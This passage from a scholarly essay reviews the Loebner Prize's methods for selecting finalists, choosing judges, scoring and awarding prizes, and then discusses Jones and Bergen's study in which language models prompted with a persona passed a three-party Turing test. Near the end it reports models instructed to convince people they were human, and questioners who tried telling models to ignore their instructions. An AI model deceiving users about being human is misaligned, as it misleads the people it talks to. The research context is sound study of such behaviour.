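Loebner could not recall rejecting any entry that worked at a basic level while he ran the contest. For organisers with too many entries, he thought the best method would be to hold preliminary contests in the same format as the final, though this would also be the most work. A committee spreads the responsibility but needs meetings and may quarrel, and he had found that committees often made bad choices, "i.e., choices I disagreed with". He would have chosen the finalists alone, and he thought anyone who did so should publish their reasons and make all the entries available for comparison, so that others could point out mistakes before the next contest.

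Loebner disliked using an entrance fee to reduce the number of entrants, because it would discriminate against the poor and make the contest look like a scheme to make money. He preferred to demand more technical skill, as in 2004, although this also discriminates against people who are good at conversation programs but bad at communications software.

Loebner's 2006 rules covered almost any number of entries. A single valid entry would win outright, and two to four would go straight to the final. With five to eight, judges would question the programs in a preliminary round. With nine to 32, test questions would first cut the field to eight. If there were more than 32, only the earliest arrivals would count, unless Loebner invited others of outstanding merit. The preliminary round had no confederates, although Loebner advises using the format of the final.

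In practice, Shah wrote, Loebner picked the finalists himself every year from 2004 until Reading took over in 2008. He had nothing to decide in 2007 and 2009, when there were only three entries each year. In 2009, Embar took Chip to Loebner's office in New Jersey and learned that it would be in the final if it ran.

Reading's preliminary contest was much larger. More than a hundred judges, aged between 8 and 64, chose six of the thirteen entries. *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game* explains that they questioned one program at a time, whereas the final paired each program with a human. Shah (2009) reports in *Winner of 2008 Loebner Prize for Artificial Intelligence* that the best two programs in the preliminaries still took the first two places in the final. Five programs competed there, so this would happen by chance one time in ten. The result is mild evidence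 that a round without confederates can find the right finalists.

The selection method also affected what people built. In *My Loebner Prize Contest 2008 Reflections*, Embar describes spending five months on Chip, a program that could answer the screening questions from 2007, such as whether a grape is larger than a grapefruit. But the 2008 judges wanted to chat about Chip's favourite sport and colour, and it missed the final. Shah mentions an entry, almost certainly Chip, that invited a judge to ask whether an orange or the moon was larger. When the judge asked about a house and a mouse instead, the program failed.

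Ten years later the organisers came close to the openness Loebner had wanted. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) contains the answers of eleven programs to the same twenty questions, with a mark from 0 to 2 for each answer. Tutor led with 27 points out of 40, followed by Mitsuku with 25, Uberbot with 22 and Colombina with 21. Arckon came fifth with 20.

The marking, which anyone can check, was uneven. When asked who said "I have a dream", Tutor replied that it was not sure who and received 2 points, while Momo replied that it didn't know who and received 1. Tutor earned at least nine points by politely not answering. Rewarding this is defensible in a test of how human a program seems, since people do it too, but the marking gave little credit for understanding. Two questions required a program to work out what a pronoun referred to, as in Dennett's rejected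 qualifying exercises. One said that a chicken roosting with a fox may be eaten, and asked what may be eaten. The other concerned someone who left a film to go to the toilet because "it was too long". Only Momo answered both correctly, but it came eighth, and Mitsuku went on to win the final.

### Contests without confederates

Loebner told organisers who could not obtain a communications program that a contest without humans was better than no contest, provided that no entry was a serious contender for the Silver or Gold prize. He didn't recommend leaving humans out, and agreed that a Turing test needs at least one for comparison. But the winners of his contests had plainly been machines, and the judges were deciding which machine seemed most human. He was confident that the same programs would have won without any human confederates.

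The 2019 contest came closest to testing Loebner's prediction. The AISB moved it to Swansea University, as part of an exhibition on creativity in computers, and dropped both the confederates and the usual panel of judges. For four days, members of the public, including schoolchildren, talked to seventeen programs that they knew were not human. Mitsuku won again, having won the previous three contests, in which judges compared the programs with people. This result fits the prediction but can't confirm it, because so many other things changed that year.

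His excuse for leaving out the humans did not apply, because the organisers already had software that could connect them. Without a hidden person for comparison, the public could say which program they found most humanlike but not whether any could pass for human, and no contest followed.

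## Judges, confederates and scoring

Loebner's advice on recruitment takes up two sentences of his chapter in Epstein and colleagues' collection. He recommends journalists as both judges and confederates because they are willing, intelligent and inquisitive and have "the power of publicity and the need for a story". The first three qualities would help anyone questioning a hidden player, and the other two help get the contest into the newspapers.

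Shah and Warwick, who organised the 2008 contest at Reading, suspect in *From the Buzzing in Turing's Head to Machine Intelligence Contests* (2010) that the advice to use journalists as judges has more to do with the sponsor's need to be in the story. They thought Loebner's usual four judges were too few. They favoured a large panel drawn from all parts of society, because Turing's forecast was about an "average interrogator". According to Shah, Loebner's own judges between 2004 and 2007 included philosophers, computer scientists and AI specialists as well as journalists.

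### What makes a good judge

The philosopher Luciano Floridi judged at Reading with his colleagues Mariarosaria Taddeo and Matteo Turilli. All three were critical of their fellow judges, some of whom had asked "are you a computer?" or "do you believe in God?" A person and a program can both answer yes or no to these questions, so the answers don't help a judge tell them apart. The three wanted questions that a player could answer only by understanding them. When Floridi asked the program Jabberwacky whose hand he would be holding if they shook hands, it replied that we live in eternity. The three saw no more reason to let the untrained "man in the street" judge such a test than to let him check a nuclear power station.

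Shah answered that everybody will have to live with these machines, so everybody should have a say in judging them. Shah and Warwick (2010) gave a sharper reply in *Hidden interlocutor misidentification in practical Turing Tests*. The three philosophers took part in nine of the 96 tests and got less than 56% right, which would be five correct answers out of nine. They mistook machines for humans and a human for a machine without noticing. Nine tests are too few to measure anyone's skill, but the result weakens the philosophers' claim that one good question is nearly always enough to tell a human from a machine.

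Wallace makes the opposite complaint in Epstein and colleagues' book. Loebner's judges know they are there to expose programs, so they ask things nobody would ask in casual conversation, such as which room of her house Mary is standing in if she is mowing the lawn. He thinks such riddles would drive most people out of an online chat room. He is probably right, but Turing's questioner is also trying to identify the machine, and a judge who only made pleasant conversation would not be playing Turing's game. Wallace's point matters more for what a result can predict, because a program that fails the riddle about Mary may still fool many people who have no reason to be suspicious.

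The choice of judges therefore largely determines how hard the test is. Shieber reports that computer experts could easily tell the programs from the people in 1991, when the committee had deliberately kept such experts off the panel. Shah and Warwick quote Kenneth Ford, Clark Glymour and Patrick Hayes, who called the Turing test "a poorly designed experiment, depending entirely on the competence of the judge". Loebner's chapter offers no guidance on how much judges should know about computers.

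### Humans taken for machines

Judges also mistake people for machines, which researchers call the confederate effect. An early case was the Shakespeare enthusiast in 1991. At the University of Surrey in 2003, nine judges questioned the players one at a time, and each of the two confederates received the lowest rating, "definitely a machine", from two judges. One of these judges rated the winning program "probably a human". At Reading, a journalist from *The Times* took the program Eugene Goostman for a human and the human competing against it, who was not a native English speaker, for a machine. *Human misidentification in Turing tests* analyses further cases from tests held at Bletchley Park in June 2012.

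Some of this may come from how confederates understand their job. Hill, in *What Role Does the Hidden Human Play in the Turing Test?*, could find no discussion of the instructions that organisers give them, such as whether to answer personal questions, or whether to solve a mathematical puzzle or dismiss it as silly. Under Loebner's 2006 rules, players should come across as humans answering truthfully, but the rules don't cover whether a confederate may refuse a question. At Reading, the organisers recruited Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges on the spot. When Floridi asked him the question about the handshake, Hodges objected that the conversation shouldn't mention bodily contact. Floridi still recognised him as human, but a less experienced judge might have taken the reply for a program's evasion.

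### Ratings and cycles

When Loebner first ran the contest, each judge gave every player a numerical rating. The entry with the highest median rating won, and he broke ties by comparing mean ratings. The median is the middle rating, so one eccentric judge has little effect on it.

Loebner granted that ratings are quick and easy, but objected that they impose transitivity on the data. Because ratings are numbers, if program A is rated above B and B above C, then A must be rated above C. Opinions about which program seems more human may not follow this pattern.

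Suppose one judge ranks three programs A, B, C, from most to least human. A second judge ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three judges then put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. Each judge's ranking is consistent, but the majority rankings form a cycle, so there is no most human program. The French mathematician Condorcet described the same paradox in voting in the 18th century.

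Ratings make the circle look like an ordinary tie. If each judge gives 3 points to the best program, 2 to the next and 1 to the last, all three programs have a median and mean of 2. If the first judge is generous and gives A 5 points instead of 3, the medians stay the same, but A's mean rises to 2.67 and A wins on the tie-break, even though two of the three judges still think C is more human than A.

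Loebner thought cycles likely because seeming human has several dimensions. On that view, a single judge's preferences could also form a cycle. If the three rankings in the example were for wit, knowledge and memory instead of coming from three judges, a judge who always preferred the program that was better on two of the three would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Loebner remarked that a contest with no most human program would be "exceedingly vexatious" to its sponsor. It would have been especially so for him, since he insisted on a winner every year.

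### The paired contests of 2004 and 2006

Loebner's remedy was paired comparison, as in Turing's own game. The 2004 final had four entries, four confederates and four judges. Each judge met every entry and every confederate once, in four pairs of one entry and one confederate, and split 100 points between the two in each pair.

The judges managed this easily, but some split the points 1–99 and others 45–55. Adding up such scores gives more influence to the judges with the wider spread. Suppose three cautious judges each give program P 48 points and program Q 45, while a fourth gives P 5 and Q 40. Q wins by 175 points to 149, although three of the four judges scored P higher. Loebner therefore wanted to turn each judge's scores into ranks. P would then win with three first places and one second. But ranking removes large gaps between scores whether they reflect strong opinions or carelessness,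 and the fourth judge may have had a good reason for giving P only 5.

Ranks also can't correct for differences between confederates. An entry's 48 points depend partly on the confederate it was paired with, who might have been dull, foreign or, as in 2004, talking through a defective program.

Loebner's rules for 2006 rotate the confederates. A table shows which confederate each judge compared with each entry.

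| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Confederate 1 | Confederate 2 | Confederate 3 | Confederate 4 |
| Judge 2 | Confederate 4 | Confederate 1 | Confederate 2 | Confederate 3 |
| Judge 3 | Confederate 3 | Confederate 4 | Confederate 1 | Confederate 2 |
| Judge 4 | Confederate 2 | Confederate 3 | Confederate 4 | Confederate 1 |

Every confederate appears once in each row and once in each column, so no entry meets a dull confederate or a gullible judge more often than its rivals do. Some luck remains, because the plan uses only 16 of the 64 possible combinations of judge, confederate and entry. For example, if Judge 4 found Confederate 2 particularly stilted, only Entry 1 would benefit.

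The judges had 27 minutes with each pair, spread over seven rounds, and another 20 minutes at the end to reread their transcripts before awarding points. They could not declare a tie, so one player in each pair had to receive at least 51 points. They also could not split the points the same way twice, even if they found two programs equally bad. This made it possible to rank all eight players without ties.

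An entry earned one point for each confederate it beat, and the highest total won. If entries tied, the organisers ranked each judge's eight players from 1 to 8 and added up each entry's ranks. The lowest sum won, and the preliminary round would settle any remaining tie.

The tie-break must have decided the 2006 contest. Shah gives 28 as the highest score any judge awarded an entry that year, so no entry beat a confederate and all finished on zero. Shah attributes the fall from 48 in 2004 to changes in the contest's format, but it may only reflect the change of judges. The two panels had different judges, and Loebner had already noticed how differently judges spread their points.

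The design could not test Loebner's prediction about cycles, because the programs never competed directly against each other. It scored A, B, C and D separately against humans and gave each a total. Totals, like ratings, can only rank programs or tie them, so his method also forced an order on them, which he had criticised ratings for doing.

To look for cycles, an organiser would have to compare every pair of programs, which takes six comparisons for four programs. One round would not be enough, because only 24 of the 64 possible outcomes are free of cycles, so a judge who tossed a coin for each comparison would produce a cycle 62.5% of the time. To count as real, a cycle would have to recur in the same direction over repeated rounds.

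### The odds of winning Silver

Before the paired contests, under the 2001 rules as Wallace describes them, a program could win the Silver prize only if the judges ranked it above half the human confederates. One of the ten judges ranked ALICE above one of the two confederates, and Wallace thought ALICE might have qualified if all ten had done so. In 2006 two wins in four comparisons were enough. Loebner reasoned that two different judges would then have independently found the program more human than two different people.

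If an entry has the same probability *p* of winning each of the four comparisons and the results are independent, its chance of Silver is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>4</sup> − 4*p*(1 − *p*)<sup>3</sup>. The two subtracted terms are the chances of winning none and exactly one, the results that miss Silver.

| Chance of winning one comparison | Chance of Silver |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 5% |
| 25% | 26% |
| 50% | 69% |
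| 73% | 94% |

A perfect imitator would have an even chance of winning each comparison. Of the 16 equally likely results of four comparisons, one has no wins and four have a single win, so the imitator would miss Silver nearly a third of the time. A much weaker program, with a one-in-four chance of beating a human in each comparison, would win the medal and $25,000 about a quarter of the time.

The assumption of independence is reasonable but not safe. Each entry faces four different judges and four different confederates, which supports the assumption, but it uses the same tricks in every conversation, and the judges may share a blind spot. If the judges agreed so closely that a program fooled either all four or none, the perfect imitator's chance of Silver would drop to 50%, and the 10% program's would double to 10%.

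More comparisons would help with only one of the two errors. If an entry had to win at least 10 out of 20, the 25% program would pass about 1% of the time, but the perfect imitator would now fail in 41% of contests, because the pass mark equals its average score. A fairer rule would fail an entry only if it won clearly fewer than half of its comparisons, and would need enough comparisons to establish that.

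The programs of Loebner's day were far from this problem in long conversations. The 2004 and 2006 entries won none of their 32 comparisons. A program with a true win rate of 9% would win none of 32 only about one time in twenty, so the first row of the table, if anything, overestimates these programs.

### Five minutes at Reading

The programs did better in 2008, when Shah and Warwick cut the time to five minutes for each pair, or about two and a half minutes for each player. In *The 2008 Reading University Turing Tests*, Warwick and Shah (2016) explain that they recruited 24 judges and wanted to know whether first impressions were enough to tell people from machines. Each of the five programs had twelve tests against humans, three times as many as an entry had in Loebner's paired finals. The organisers also included some pairs of humans and some pairs of machines without telling the judges,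 to catch anyone who automatically called one player human and the other a machine.

The winner, Fred Roberts's program Elbot, fooled three of its twelve judges, or 25%. Fooling a fourth would have taken it past Turing's 30%, and *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game* confirms that no machine reached that mark. With only twelve tests, luck could have affected the result a lot, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 57%. The figure also differs slightly from a win rate in Loebner's sense, because a judge at Reading could call both players human. A program could therefore fool a judge without seeming more human than its rival.

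The machine pairs used Elbot and Eugene Goostman, a pairing of programs that Loebner's own design never included. But two programs can't form a cycle, and the judges only had to say what each player was.

### Jones and Bergen's test

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) used paired comparison on a far larger scale. They recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to join research studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the questioner and four as the hidden human. The questioner had five minutes to exchange messages with a person and a machine on a split screen, then had to say which was the person.

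Jones and Bergen tested two large language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, each with two sets of instructions. The basic set told the model to convince the questioner that it was human, and supplied the rules of the game and some recent news. The other added a persona, a rather introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they also tested an older model, GPT-4o, with the basic instructions, and a version of ELIZA, which they expected questioners to identify as a machine.

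The table gives the results of 1,023 games. The last column applies the Silver formula to each win rate.

| Machine | Chosen as the human | Chance of two wins in four |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | 49% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 45% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 20% |

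Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if questioners do no better than chance at picking out the human. Inattentive questioners would also score at chance, so the study needed ELIZA as a check. Questioners picked out the human against ELIZA well above chance, so they could tell some machines from people. Both models passed with the persona. Without it, they fell clearly short among the undergraduates but not among the Prolific participants.

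ELIZA's score is awkward for Loebner's threshold, because with judges like these and five minutes per pair, a program from the 1960s would have nearly a one in four chance of winning Silver. Some questioners judged ELIZA to be human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. This supports Wallace's remark that a judge's expectations have an enormous effect.

GPT-4.5's score of 73% may also be too high. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* argues that the ideal score is 50% and that a machine should never outperform humans on this test. A machine that does is distinguishable from people, in a sense, because it seems more human than they do. Jones and Bergen reply that questioners compare each player with their own idea of a human, and that some real people fit that idea better than others. This seems right, and it applies equally to Loebner's confederates.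 How well they set the standard depends on how closely they match what the judges expect.

The study differs from Loebner's contest in several ways that probably helped the machines. His judges had 27 minutes with each pair and then reread the transcripts, while the median game here lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages. Jones and Bergen partly addressed this by repeating the test with 205 Prolific participants and a fixed 15 minutes, which is still little more than half of what Loebner allowed. The extra time lowered ELIZA's win rate to 17%, but GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5, won 59% of its games with the persona, and Llama 3.1 won 56%.

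Jones and Bergen's questioners were also ordinary members of the public, whereas Loebner's panels included specialists. Questioners who knew more about language models were not noticeably more accurate, but Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts. They suggest doing so in future and rewarding correct answers.

The persona resembles the characters that Loebner's entrants spent months writing for their programs. Whalen's night cleaner, for example, served much the same purpose as the slangy introvert. The models lacked the entrants' judgement about which character to play. As Bergen put it in UC San Diego's announcement, they can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". The human players had no persona to follow, and Jones and Bergen wonder whether they would have matched the models if told to play a slangy 19-year-old too.

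The transcripts also offer evidence about what judges should ask. Questioners made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick to make a model drop its instructions, such as telling it to ignore them. Jones and Bergen can't tell whether these methods worked or whether better questioners happened to choose them. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective, probably because the models were trained on so much text about both.
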